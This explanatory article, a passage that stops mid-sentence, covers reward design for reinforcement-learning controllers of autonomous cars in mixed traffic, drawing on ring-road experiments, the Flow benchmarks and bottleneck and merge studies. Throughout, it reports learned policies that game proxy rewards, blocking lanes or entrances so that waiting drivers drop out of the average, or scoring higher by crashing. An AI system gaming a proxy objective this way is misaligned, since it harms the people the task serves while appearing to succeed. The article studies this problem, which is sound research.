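# Reward design for controlled vehicles in traffic with human drivers

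## How can a few controlled cars change the traffic around them?

Mixed autonomy is traffic in which a computer controller drives some of the vehicles and people drive the rest. A controlled vehicle is one whose acceleration, lane or route the controller chooses, and the penetration rate is the share of vehicles on the road that are controlled. Much congestion comes from the way drivers brake and speed up behind one another, so a few cars driven differently can change the flow of a whole road.

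Since about 2017, some researchers have used reinforcement learning to find those habits. A program tries many ways of driving in a simulator and shifts toward the ones that earn a higher score. People write the rule for scoring, called the reward function, which determines whose speed, delay, fuel use and safety affect what the cars learn to do.

### Jams with nothing in the road

In an experiment published in 2008, the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres around and asked the drivers to go steadily at 30 km/h. The track had no junctions, roadworks or slow lorries. According to *An accident?* (2008), an Institute of Physics release about the work, the cars flowed freely at first, then one driver's change of speed travelled around the ring and briefly brought cars to a standstill. This is a stop-and-go wave, a band of slow traffic that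 travels backward along a road as drivers brake when they reach the back of it and speed up as they leave the front.

Some of the same physicists later varied the number of cars in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013). They ran sessions with 10 to 40 cars on a 314-metre ring marked out in an indoor baseball stadium in Nagoya. With 25 cars, traffic stayed smooth. With 28 or more, jams appeared, and in one session with 30 cars the jam moved backward at about 20 km/h, roughly the speed of jams on real expressways. The same number of cars on the same road can jam or not, depending on how people drive. On the first day, the student drivers were very cautious, and their speeds did not become more uneven as more cars were added.

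### Why each follower makes it worse

The standard formula for simulating how a person follows the car in front is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, write a driver's acceleration as

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,\bigl(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta}\bigr) \;-\; a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

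Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ the closing speed (own speed minus the leader's). The first part of the formula describes driving on an empty road, where the driver accelerates at up to $a$ and eases off near the desired speed $v_0$. The second part, $a\,(s^*/s)^2$, is braking, which grows as the actual gap shrinks relative to the desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap is the sum of the space $s_0$ a driver leaves when stationary, a distance $vT$ that keeps a time gap of $T$ seconds, and an extra margin when closing in on the leader. The constant $b$ is a comfortable rate of braking, and $\delta$ controls how the acceleration falls as the driver nears $v_0$.

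*Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) uses $v_0$ = 30 m/s, $T$ = 1 s, $a$ = 1 m/s², $b$ = 1.5 m/s², $\delta$ = 4 and a standing gap of 2 m. With these values, a driver who is travelling at 5 m/s behind a leader at the same speed wants a gap of 7 metres, and at that gap neither speeds up nor slows down. If the leader slows to 4 m/s, the desired gap rises to about 9 metres and the driver brakes at about 0.67 m/s². Once both cars are travelling at 4 m/s, a gap of 6 metres is enough, so the gap can shrink by one metre while the driver slows. But it shrinks by more than that before the two speeds match, and the driver has to drop below 4 m/s to widen it again. The next driver therefore meets a deeper dip in speed than the first one did.

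Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give the test for small disturbances. Let $k_s$, $k_v$ and $k_l$ be the change in a driver's acceleration per extra metre of gap, per extra m/s of own speed, and per extra m/s of the leader's speed. With $k_s$ positive and $k_v$ negative, the line is string stable if

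$$k_v^2 - k_l^2 \ge 2k_s$$

For the IDM driver above, at 5 m/s, the left side is about 0.42 and the right about 0.57, so the wave grows. Increasing the time gap from one second to two changes these to 0.338 and 0.333, which just meets the stability condition. This fits Treiber and colleagues' general finding that traffic in the model becomes less stable when drivers keep shorter time gaps, accelerate more weakly, or brake later and harder.

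### One car against the wave

If driving habits cause a jam, changing one driver's habits might remove it. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, using a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars, one of them controlled. They let a wave form, then changed how the controlled car drove.

In run A the car used a rule named FollowerStopper, which holds a set speed when the gap is safe and slows for the car ahead when it is not. The researchers chose the set speed. In run B a trained human driver did much the same by watching the speedometer. In run C the controller calculated its own target from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. In all three runs, when the car ahead accelerated out of the jam, the controlled car did not speed up to keep close to it, so a gap opened. When the car ahead braked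 again, the gap absorbed the slowdown, and the drivers behind needed to brake much less.

| Run | Fuel, litres per 100 km | Hard braking, events per vehicle per km | Throughput, vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: FollowerStopper | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B: trained human | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C: own average speed | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

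In run A, controlling one car in 21 cut fuel use by 42.5% and raised throughput by 14.1%. These comparisons are favorable because they set the interval with the wave against the best interval under control. The wave nearly disappeared at a set speed of 7.5 m/s but came back at 8 m/s, which was slightly faster than the traffic could go. The other drivers were told to put "an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead", and nobody could overtake.

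The measures did not all improve together either. In run C, fuel use and braking improved while throughput fell slightly. In run A, the highest throughput, 2,133 vehicles per hour, came after the human driver had taken back control of the car and the wave was returning. Which minutes of that run were best would therefore depend on whether a designer wanted only throughput or only smooth driving.

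The effect also occurs on highways. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* that one controlled car in one of four lanes of Interstate 24 near Nashville reduced the swings in speed around it. This happened during a 100-vehicle test in November 2022, which Piccoli (2023) also describes in *Control of multi-agent systems*.

Adaptive cruise control, which already keeps a set gap in many cars on sale, shows that automation alone does not reduce traffic waves. It tends to make them worse, because manufacturers tune it for a comfortable ride and it responds slowly. Korbmacher and colleagues recount a test of seven such cars, none of which was string stable at any setting, meaning that disturbances grew as they passed back from car to car. In a line of eight vehicles, a disturbance of 6 mph at the front grew to 19 mph at the back.

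### Letting the car learn

The FollowerStopper rule came from people who already understood the wave. Reinforcement learning asks for less prior knowledge. At each time step the road has a state, meaning the position and speed of every vehicle. The controlled car receives an observation, usually a small part of that state. A policy, the learned rule, turns the observation into an action such as an acceleration. The reward function then returns a number for that step. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of rewards,

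$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

All the trial and error takes place in simulation. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) is an open-source program that moves each simulated vehicle individually. Wu and colleagues connected it to learning algorithms with software called Flow. In each cycle, Flow reads speeds and positions from SUMO and passes them to the policy as its observation. The policy returns an acceleration, which Flow converts into a new speed for the controlled car. SUMO then moves every vehicle forward, using the IDM for the simulated human drivers, and Flow computes the reward. After many cycles, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and the process repeats.

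Wu and colleagues simulated the ring with 22 cars, one of which was trained by reinforcement learning. It observed its own speed, the relative speed of the car ahead, and the gap between them. The reward combined the average speed of all the vehicles with a penalty for accelerating. Each step lasted a tenth of a second and the discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.999, so a reward 100 seconds away counted for about 37% of an immediate one. After training on six million samples, which took six hours on three ordinary processors, the policy brought traffic on a 260-metre ring close to 4.82 m/s, the speed at which all the cars could travel evenly. With FollowerStopper, the cars reached 4.15 m/s in the same simulation.

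The result is impressive, but it comes from a simulation in which every other driver follows one formula plus some random noise. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that models like the IDM reproduce overall traffic patterns but miss much of the variety and adaptation of real drivers. One consequence appears in the ring simulation, where one of the learned policies left the largest gaps of any controller tested. Large gaps do no harm on a single lane, but Wu and colleagues note that on a multi-lane road smaller gaps would discourage other drivers from cutting in.

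### The other drivers are part of the environment

According to Rahmani and colleagues, a method that trains one controller usually treats everyone else on the road as part of the environment. On the simulated ring, this puts the other 21 drivers in the same category as the length of the track. The algorithm can discover how they respond to the controlled car and use those responses, but the mathematics does not represent them as people with goals of their own.

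A controlled car can influence the cars around it by slowing down, opening space or blocking a lane. When it slows down on a single lane, every car behind it must slow down too. *Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts* (2022) compares this to ramp metering, where traffic signals limit the rate at which cars join a motorway. In the paper, controlled cars match the speed of the traffic further ahead, which holds back the flow behind them and prevents dense traffic from building up. Vinitsky (2019), in *Autonomous vehicles for social good*, describes a simulated on-ramp where controlled cars on the main road speed up to open space, so that the cars behind can brake gently when a human driver merges aggressively.

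Training does not account for whether these effects are good for the people affected unless the reward includes it. On the ring, the reward includes the average speed of all 22 cars, so a delay to any human driver lowers it. If the designer had used the controlled car's own speed instead, the drivers behind could lose just as much time, but the reward would not include their loss.

The kind of road also affects what a reward measures. A ring is a closed network, with a fixed set of vehicles. Its throughput is the number of cars per metre times their average speed. Since the number of cars per metre is fixed, throughput rises and falls with average speed, and the average still includes any car that another delays. Vehicles enter and leave an open network, such as Vinitsky's simplified model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. Treiber and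 colleagues note that long-run behaviour depends on density in a closed system and on inflow in an open one. Controlled cars can therefore change how many vehicles are on an open road, and an average over those vehicles leaves out any car still waiting to enter.

On the toy bridge, where one car in ten was controlled, the controlled cars learned to limit the rate at which traffic reached the last narrowing, and throughput rose by 35%. The outcome the designers wanted, less congestion, is called the true objective. The algorithm optimised a proxy reward, a number that stood in for that objective. Vinitsky reported the two separately, with one set of graphs for the proxy rewards used in training and another for measures such as delay per vehicle or total outflow, the number of vehicles leaving per hour.

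Outflow is only a proxy for how well a road serves the people on it. Vinitsky observes that fully blocking one lane of the bridge can raise outflow significantly but leave the drivers in that lane much worse off. If the designer also cares about those drivers, a policy that learns to block the lane may score higher on the proxy reward while doing worse on the true objective. Researchers call this reward hacking.

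## What have researchers told the controllers to maximise?

Researchers have mostly rewarded controlled cars for speed or outflow, usually depending on the type of road. In *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for three closed networks and three open ones. On the closed networks, they maximised the total distance travelled by all vehicles, which amounts to maximising average speed when the number of vehicles and the running time are fixed. On the open networks, they maximised outflow.

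An earlier proposal was broader. In slides from August 2017, Wu, Vinitsky and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, gave this example of a goal:

$$\max\; -(\text{total fuel consumption}) \;-\; \lambda\,(\text{total travel time}) \quad \text{with no collisions}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fuel the designer would use to save a second of travel. In their Flow experiments, Wu and colleagues rewarded average speed, as on the ring, and sometimes penalised excessive lane changes as well as acceleration. Later work on a real highway included fuel in the reward again.

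Even with this simple reward, the controlled cars learned something nobody had programmed: they followed one another more closely than the simulated humans did, which left more room for everyone else. On a 230-metre ring with 22 cars, three controlled cars in a row raised the average speed by about 4% over all-human traffic, and eleven raised it by 27%. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Behaviors in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, call this platooning and report that it can raise the speed on a ring above the theoretical limit, which assumes that every car keeps a human-sized gap.

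### A target speed for every vehicle

Flow also includes a reward based on a desired speed, which the designer picks. A personal project page, *reward redesign*, reproduces the code, which amounts to this formula:

$$r = \frac{\max\bigl(\lVert \mathbf{d}\rVert - \lVert \mathbf{v}-\mathbf{d}\rVert,\; 0\bigr)}{\lVert \mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of the vehicles' actual speeds, and $\mathbf{d}$ is a list of the same length with the desired speed $d$ in every place. The double bars mean the norm of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. $\lVert \mathbf{v}-\mathbf{d}\rVert$ measures how far the traffic as a whole is from the desired speed, and $\lVert \mathbf{d}\rVert$ is that distance when every vehicle is standing still. The reward is 1 when all the vehicles travel at the desired speed and 0 when none moves. It includes every vehicle on the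 network, human-driven or controlled, unless the designer limits it to certain stretches of road.

Suppose there are four cars and the desired speed is 10 m/s. Then $\lVert \mathbf{d}\rVert = \sqrt{4 \times 10^2} = 20$. If all four cars travel at 8 m/s, each is 2 m/s short, the distance is $\sqrt{4 \times 2^2} = 4$, and the reward is $(20-4)/20 = 0.8$. If three cars travel at 10 m/s and the fourth at 2 m/s, the distance is 8 and the reward is 0.6. The average speed is 8 m/s in both cases, so a reward based only on the average would be the same.

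The norm lowers the score when speeds are unequal. If $m$ is the average speed and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the speeds, then, as long as the result is above zero, the formula is the same as

$$r = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{(d-m)^2 + \sigma^2}}{d}$$

A controller can therefore raise its score by increasing the cars' average speed or by making their speeds more even, and speeding up the slowest car does both.

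This gives slow vehicles some protection, but less as the number of vehicles grows. If one car out of $n$ stands still and the rest travel at the desired speed, the reward is $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 with four cars, about 0.73 with 14 and 0.9 with 100. A reward based on average speed would fall by less in each case, only 1% with 100 cars, and its penalty for one stopped car also shrinks as vehicles are added.

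The desired speed also affects how heavily the reward penalises uneven speeds. If the designer raises it from 10 to 30 m/s in the four-car example, the even traffic scores 0.267 and the uneven traffic 0.258. The gap between them shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.01 because every car is now so far from the target that the differences between cars barely affect the score. A target can also be too low. With a target of 5 m/s, four cars travelling smoothly at 8 m/s score only 0.4, and the controller would learn to slow them down. Yan and colleagues list the need to tune the desired speed among the drawbacks of earlier work.

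### A penalty for following closely

In 2018 the Flow researchers released a set of standard problems so that others could compare their algorithms, described by Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic*. One is a highway with an on-ramp, where a car joining from the ramp can set off a stop-and-go wave. The reward for this road combines the desired-speed reward with a penalty for small gaps. In terms of time gaps, it has the form

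$$r_{\text{merge}} = r_{\text{speed}} \;-\; \alpha \sum_{i \,\in\, C} \max\!\left(\frac{\tau_{\min}-\tau_i}{\tau_{\min}},\; 0\right)$$

where $C$ is the set of controlled cars, $\tau_i$ is the time gap of car $i$, $\tau_{\min}$ is the smallest gap the designer accepts without a penalty, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. Take $\tau_{\min}$ = 1 second and $\alpha$ = 0.1. A controlled car travelling at 20 m/s, 10 metres behind the car in front, has a time gap of half a second and costs the system 0.05. A car with a gap of one second or more costs nothing.

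The speed part of this reward includes every vehicle on the road, while the gap part includes only the controlled cars, whose gaps the controller can choose.

The case for the penalty is that longer gaps absorb braking, as the controlled car's gap did on the ring. Vinitsky describes an all-human simulation of a merge in which cars on the main road travel close together, so when someone merges sharply, the cars behind brake quickly and bunch up.

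Rewarding long gaps is an example of reward shaping, which means adding a reward for behaviour that designers value only because they expect it to help. How well this works depends on how accurate that expectation is. On the ring, controlled cars raised everyone's speed by closing up behind one another, which a penalty for short gaps would have discouraged. Yan and colleagues object to shaping because it takes laborious tuning and ties the controller to human intuition, which may be wrong on more complicated roads.

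### Counting cars as they leave

Where a road loses lanes, the number of cars that get through depends on how many try to enter. *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues, 2020) measured this on the toy model of the Bay Bridge, first without controlled cars, at inflows from 400 to 3,500 vehicles per hour. Below 2,300 there was no congestion. Above 2,500 a jam almost always formed, outflow dropped to about 1,550, and the jam did not clear unless inflow stayed low for a long time. Engineers call this fall in outflow a capacity drop, and getting more cars through requires limiting how many enter.

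The reward at each time step was the number of vehicles that had just left:

$$r_t = \frac{n_t}{N}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of vehicles, human-driven or controlled, that left the road during the step, and $N$ = 50 only scales the totals to a convenient size. Over 1,000 seconds, an outflow of 1,550 vehicles per hour gives a total of about 8.6, and 2,034 vehicles per hour gives about 11.3. Every departing vehicle adds the same amount, whether it drove straight through or waited ten minutes, and a vehicle still in the queue adds nothing.

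This reward is simple but hard to learn from. A car that enters the bottleneck gets no reward traceable to that action for at least 20 steps. Every controlled car receives the same reward, so it is hard to determine which car's driving improved it. Once the road is jammed, one car holding back makes almost no difference, so the controllers may never learn that the jam can clear.

At an inflow of 3,500 vehicles per hour, the best-informed controllers still raised outflow to 1,817 vehicles per hour with 5% of the vehicles controlled and to 2,034 with 40%. Besides sensing their neighbours, these cars received the number of vehicles in the bottleneck and the average speeds on the road around it. At 40%, they did as well as traffic lights that metered the same entrance.

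In these tests no vehicle could change lanes. When the researchers let human drivers change lanes but did not retrain the controllers, outflow fell sharply if only a small share of vehicles were controlled. As soon as a controlled car at the front of the queue moved off, other drivers switched into its lane, and the car could no longer limit how many followed. Much of the gain therefore depended on people being unable to get around the controlled cars. The researchers suggest painting lines that forbid lane changes at the bottleneck.

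### Intersections without traffic lights

Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, also rewarded outflow, this time where two streams of traffic cross. Their reward was

$$r_t = \lambda_o \times \text{outflow}_t \;-\; \lambda_c \times \text{collisions}_t$$

with $\lambda_o$ = 1 and $\lambda_c$ = 5, so that one collision cancels out five departures. Both counts cover the whole network. The simulated intersections had no signals, nobody turned, and each controlled car could accelerate, brake or hold its speed.

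The controlled cars learned to act like traffic lights. A controlled car approaching the crossing held back the vehicles behind it while a group from the other direction went through, and then the two directions swapped. The busier direction got larger groups. The reward had no term for taking turns, but frequent switching wastes time at a crossing, so letting cars through in batches helps increase the number that leave.

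Yan and Wu compared the policy's outflow with that of the best signal timings they could find for each of 16 combinations of inflow. On a network with two crossings, the policy came close to that standard with a third of the vehicles controlled. It did worse with 10% or 15% controlled, probably because too few cars were controlled to direct the traffic, and with 50% or 100%, probably because so many cars are harder to train together. At a single crossing with traffic from all four directions, controlling 50% of vehicles worked much better than controlling 33%.

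"Near-optimal" here refers only to outflow. Yan and Wu decided against measuring total trip time because queues on an overloaded road keep growing, so the result would depend on how long the simulation runs. The simulation dropped any vehicle that could not enter because its lane was full, so these drivers had no effect on the reward and their delay did not appear in the results.

### The first benchmark scores

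The 2018 benchmarks covered the merge, the bottleneck, a grid of traffic lights and a figure eight (a closed track that crosses itself). A poster by Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues, *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning in Mixed Autonomy Traffic*, gives the scores of four learning algorithms, averaged over 40 runs. The table shows the best algorithm in each case.

| Road | Controlled vehicles | Measure | Human drivers only | Best learned policy |
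|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure eight | 1 of 14 | Average speed, m/s | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| Figure eight | 14 of 14 | Average speed, m/s | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Merge | 10% | Average speed, m/s | 7.4 | 15.0 |
| Merge | 33% | Average speed, m/s | 7.4 | 17.3 |
| Bottleneck, 4 lanes to 1 | 10% | Outflow, vehicles per hour | 1,023 | 1,360 |
| Bottleneck, 8 lanes to 2 | 10% | Outflow, vehicles per hour | 1,889 | 2,324 |

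These gains are large, but individual runs at the bottleneck varied a lot. At the smaller bottleneck, the standard deviation was 263 vehicles per hour with human drivers and 200 with the learned policy, so a bad run with controlled cars could be worse than a good run without them. On the grid, the algorithms controlled the traffic lights instead of the cars and barely improved on the baseline.

A low score does not necessarily mean a bad reward. On the figure-eight track, fourteen controlled cars scored lower than one controlled car, yet a controller in charge of all fourteen could in principle match that car's score by making the other thirteen drive like humans. The training had therefore failed to find a better policy. Wu and colleagues had reached about 14 m/s on a similar track with every car controlled. Vinitsky was "fairly certain" that none of the benchmark results was the best possible.

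### One reward for everyone, or one for each car

All the rewards above, apart from the gap penalty, add up results for the whole road. Each controlled car can instead be rewarded for its own speed. Yan and colleagues set up both versions on a ring with 22 vehicles, one of them controlled. Their "global" reward is the average speed of all 22 vehicles, and their "greedy" reward is the speed of the controlled car alone.

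On a single-lane ring, the two rewards are similar over a long run. No car can overtake, so none can travel more than one lap further than another. At 4.8 m/s, a car covers about 18 laps of a 260-metre ring in 1,000 seconds, so the controlled car's distance is within about 6% of any other car's, and it cannot gain much in the long run by holding others up. The rewards can still differ over a few seconds. They can differ for much longer on the two-lane ring that Yan and colleagues also built, where the controlled car could get ahead at other drivers' expense because it could change lanes and the other 43 vehicles could not.

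A reward for the whole system seems the better choice for real traffic, because a car that always drives as fast as it can may cause congestion behind it. But with a shared reward it is hard to tell which car deserves the credit, and harder still with more controlled cars. Yan and Wu therefore expect that large networks may need separate local rewards. Yan and colleagues suggest local throughput, which would reward a car for the flow nearby. That is easier to learn from, but it leaves out any delay the car causes further away. Researchers have also tried mixing a car's own speed with the speed of the vehicles around it.

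The choice of reward affects traffic even when only one car is controlled. *Reinforcement learning-based adaptive speed controllers in mixed autonomy condition* (2024) describes simulations that varied the weights on three goals: traffic flow, even speeds, and the controlled car's own speed. Favouring flow made speeds oscillate, especially where the controlled car passed through thinning traffic. Favouring even speeds made traffic more uniform. When the car's own speed had the most weight, the car still broke up waves by opening areas of light traffic, but its sudden speed changes caused new disturbances.

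### When a run can end early

Adding a constant to every reward, or subtracting one, can change which policy is best when runs differ in length. Simulations often stop when a car crashes, so the constant can determine whether crashing earns a higher total reward than driving on. If all runs last equally long, the constant changes every total by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

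If traffic earns 0.6 per step under the desired-speed reward, a run of 1,000 steps totals 600, ignoring the discount factor, and a run that ends in a crash after ten steps totals 6. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes perfect traffic score 0 and anything worse score below 0. The full run then totals −400 and the run with the crash totals −4, so the controller scores higher by crashing, because the crash ends the penalties.

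Flow's desired-speed reward is designed to avoid this problem. According to the software's documentation, it measures how far the traffic's deviation from the desired speed is below the maximum allowed, rather than the deviation itself, so a run cut short by a collision loses reward. Flow also sets a floor of zero, since a vehicle moving far above the desired speed could otherwise make the reward negative. The developers of highway-env, another driving simulator, forbid negative rewards in most of its tasks to avoid the same problem. The parking task is an exception, with a reward of minus the distance from the correct position and an extra penalty for a collision.

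Such a penalty can work if it is large enough. In the example above, it would have to exceed 396 to make crashing worse than finishing the run. The 2017 goal of minimising fuel and travel time, which gives a negative reward at every step, avoided the problem by ruling out collisions altogether. On Yan and colleagues' open roads, a collision removed the vehicles involved but did not end the run. On their closed roads a collision did end the run, and the sign of the reward could matter again because, during training, they subtracted the running average from each reward, which made any below-average step negative. The simulator's safety checks prevented most collisions, so the controller had few chances to avoid negative rewards by crashing.

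Positive rewards create the opposite incentive, to make the run last longer. This does no harm on a ring, where no car leaves. At a bottleneck, each controlled car's run ends when it drives out, and it then stops collecting rewards. In the 2020 bottleneck study, Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with two cars that each decide whether to go or wait. If both go, they cause congestion and the reward is 1. If one goes, traffic flows well and the reward is 2. If neither goes, no car leaves and the reward is 0.

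| Choice | If cars still earn rewards after leaving | If rewards stop when a car leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | 1 each | 1 each |
| One goes, one waits | 2 each | 0 for the car that goes, 2 for the car that waits |
| Both wait | 0 each | 0 each |

Both cars benefit when one goes if they keep earning rewards after they leave, but if rewards stop at the exit, the car that goes earns nothing and the one that waits earns 2. Both waiting is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither car can do better by going alone, so the two can wait indefinitely. This outcome is bad for both cars even though they share the same reward function, because they collect the reward over different lengths of time.

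Continuing to reward cars after they had left would remove this equilibrium, but a car that left early would then receive a lot of reward for events it had not influenced, which would make learning harder. Vinitsky and colleagues instead sent every departing vehicle back to the entrance during training, so that leaving no longer ended its rewards. A car might then learn to affect the bottleneck on one trip to benefit on the next, so they turned the rerouting off when they tested the finished policies.

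## When does a higher average speed mean worse traffic?

Average speed on an open road leaves out drivers still waiting to enter. Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021) found in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* that a controller can raise the average by keeping those drivers waiting. When they rewarded controlled cars for average speed at a simulated highway merge, traffic moved more than twice as fast as with human drivers alone, but fewer cars got through.

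### Cars missing from the average

Cui and colleagues compare outflow with average speed, which they calculate like this:

$$\text{average speed} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} v_{i,t}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of time steps, $n_t$ is the number of vehicles on the network at step $t$, and $v_{i,t}$ is the speed of vehicle $i$ at step $t$.

Cui and colleagues note that if cars entered at a fixed rate whatever the controller did, average speed, outflow and average delay would all rank policies in the same order. But a simulator can add a car only where there is room. According to SUMO's documentation, a new car needs free space and a safe distance to the car ahead. Otherwise, the program puts it in a queue outside the network and tries again at later steps. A car in that queue has no speed to average, and $n_t$ does not include it.

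A controlled car can raise the average speed of cars on the road by slowing down just after it enters. That leaves no room behind it, so SUMO holds the next cars outside. The cars ahead drive away, the road empties, and the cars still on it, including the controlled car, can speed up.

Suppose a controlled car driving at 5 m/s keeps ten cars from entering a road where nine others are driving at 20 m/s. The average speed of the ten cars on the road is 18.5 m/s, but it falls to 9.25 m/s if the ten waiting cars are counted at zero. If the controlled car had let them in, all twenty might have driven at 12 m/s. That would be better for the group but would score lower on a measure that counts only cars on the road. A controlled car can also raise the average by stopping on a ramp, as in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), because the highway traffic no longer has to make room for merging cars.

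### Faster traffic, fewer cars

Cui and colleagues simulated a merge with 600 metres of single-lane highway before the junction, a 200-metre ramp, and 100 metres of road after the junction. They requested inflows of 2,000 vehicles per hour on the highway, 10% of them controlled, and 200 per hour on the ramp, all human-driven. One central policy controlled up to five cars at a time. Each training run lasted 1,000 simulated seconds.

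They trained this policy with three different rewards: average speed, outflow, and the original Flow reward, which combines a desired speed with a penalty for small gaps. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

| Reward | Entered per hour | Left per hour | Average speed, m/s | Kept out per hour | Rough density, vehicles per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 1,725 | 1,558 | 7.27 | 475 | 60 |
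| Average speed | 1,408 | 1,379 | 19.34 | 792 | 20 |
| Original Flow reward | 1,769 | 1,725 | 18.95 | 431 | 25 |
| Outflow | 1,865 | 1,804 | 16.21 | 335 | 31 |

The average-speed reward produced the fastest traffic and the lowest outflow, 11% below that of human drivers. The outflow reward produced traffic about 3 m/s slower but let 425 more cars through each hour. At these speeds, driving 700 metres takes about 36 seconds under the average-speed policy and 43 under the outflow policy, so the average-speed policy saved about seven seconds for the drivers who entered.

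The number of vehicles kept out is the requested inflow of 2,200 per hour minus the actual inflow. Even human drivers kept out 475 per hour, because their jam reached back to the entrance. The average-speed policy kept out 792 per hour, although its road was nearly empty.

Density is outflow divided by speed. For human drivers, 7.27 m/s is about 26 km/h, and 1,558 vehicles per hour divided by 26 km/h is about 60 vehicles per kilometre. This is approximate because the formula assumes steady traffic on one uniform road, while here the average speed includes the ramp and more cars entered than left. The average also gives every time step the same weight, whether the road is full or almost empty. Still, a threefold difference in density is too large for these errors to explain, and it fits the blocking account. The average-speed policy raised speed mainly by reducing the number of cars on the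 road.

The total time cars spend waiting outside and driving on the highway can be roughly estimated. If the number of cars outside grew steadily over 1,000 seconds, the average-speed policy would leave about 220 of them waiting at the end. Together they would have waited about 31 hours, while the cars on the 700-metre highway would have spent only about 4 hours there. With only human drivers, cars would spend about 18 hours outside and 12 on the road. The total is therefore about 34 hours with the average-speed policy, about 30 with no controller, and about 19 with the outflow reward.

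Cui and colleagues tested each policy in 100 simulations, and the differences in inflow and outflow were statistically significant. For each reward, however, they trained three policies and kept only the one with the highest total reward, so the tests do not show how much results vary between training runs. If the reward is flawed, this selection favours the policy that best exploits the flaw.

### An earlier case at a roundabout

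*Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Remer and colleagues, 2018) had already described the problem at a simulated roundabout with two entrances, where a controlled car led the group of cars coming from each side. With the desired-speed reward and no extra penalties, the controller blocked one entrance so that cars on the other route could travel extremely fast.

Their solution was to subtract 2.5 from the reward for every stationary vehicle and 1 for every vehicle moving at no more than 0.3 m/s. The speed term adds at most 1 per step, so the penalty for one stopped car outweighs the reward for perfect traffic everywhere else. The penalty applies to a car that stops to block the entrance, because that car is inside the simulation. It still does not cover the drivers held outside, and a car that blocked the entrance at 0.5 m/s would avoid it.

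With the penalties, the car from the west learned to slow down early and let the northern group merge first. Jang and colleagues then tried the policy on small robotic cars in a 1:25 scale model city. The version trained with random noise lowered the cars' average speed from 0.26 to 0.23 m/s, but it also reduced the average time in the system from 15.7 to 14.8 seconds and the longest time from 24.0 to 18.7 seconds. These figures compare three trials with one baseline trial, so they are weak evidence of the size of the improvement.

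Even when every car is included, a higher average speed can come with a longer average travel time. If two cars cover 100 metres at 20 and 5 m/s, their speeds average 12.5 m/s and their times average 12.5 seconds. If both drive at 10 m/s, the average speed is lower, but the average time is only 10 seconds, because the faster car takes 5 seconds longer and the slower car takes 10 seconds less.

### Counting the queue outside

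Traffic engineers knew about hidden queues before anyone trained cars this way. The US Federal Highway Administration's guide *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume VI* analyzes 15 minutes of evening traffic that cameras recorded on a 1,650-foot stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. The 1,573 vehicles that entered and left in that time spent a total of about 41 hours on the stretch and an estimated 95 hours waiting to reach it.

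Dividing the distance the vehicles covered by their time on the stretch gives an average speed of about 11 mph. Including their wait in the queue lowers this to 3.4 mph. The lower figure depends on an analyst's judgement that the queue was about a mile long, and it counts the time spent in the queue but not the distance covered there. Even so, most of the delay clearly occurred in the queue, which the 11 mph figure leaves out.

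FHWA warns that leaving out such queues can also make a road improvement appear to perform worse than no improvement. A wider road lets in cars that were waiting outside the measured area, and their delay enters the figures for the first time. An analyst misled by this may reject a useful project, and a learning algorithm rewarded on the same flawed figure will search for ways to raise it.

SUMO records how long each car waits to enter, but researchers have to include that time in the result themselves. A 2022 reply in the sumo-user mailing list thread *Regarding vehicle delay in the virtual queues* explains that SUMO's usual measure of lost time starts only once a car has entered, and recommends adding the departure delay. The standard trip report also lists only cars that have finished their trips. A researcher who uses these defaults could switch from speed to delay and still miss the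 same drivers.

*Highway Congestion Reduction through Reinforcement Learning Based Eulerian Headway Control* (2024) repairs average speed by starting each car's clock at its planned entry time:

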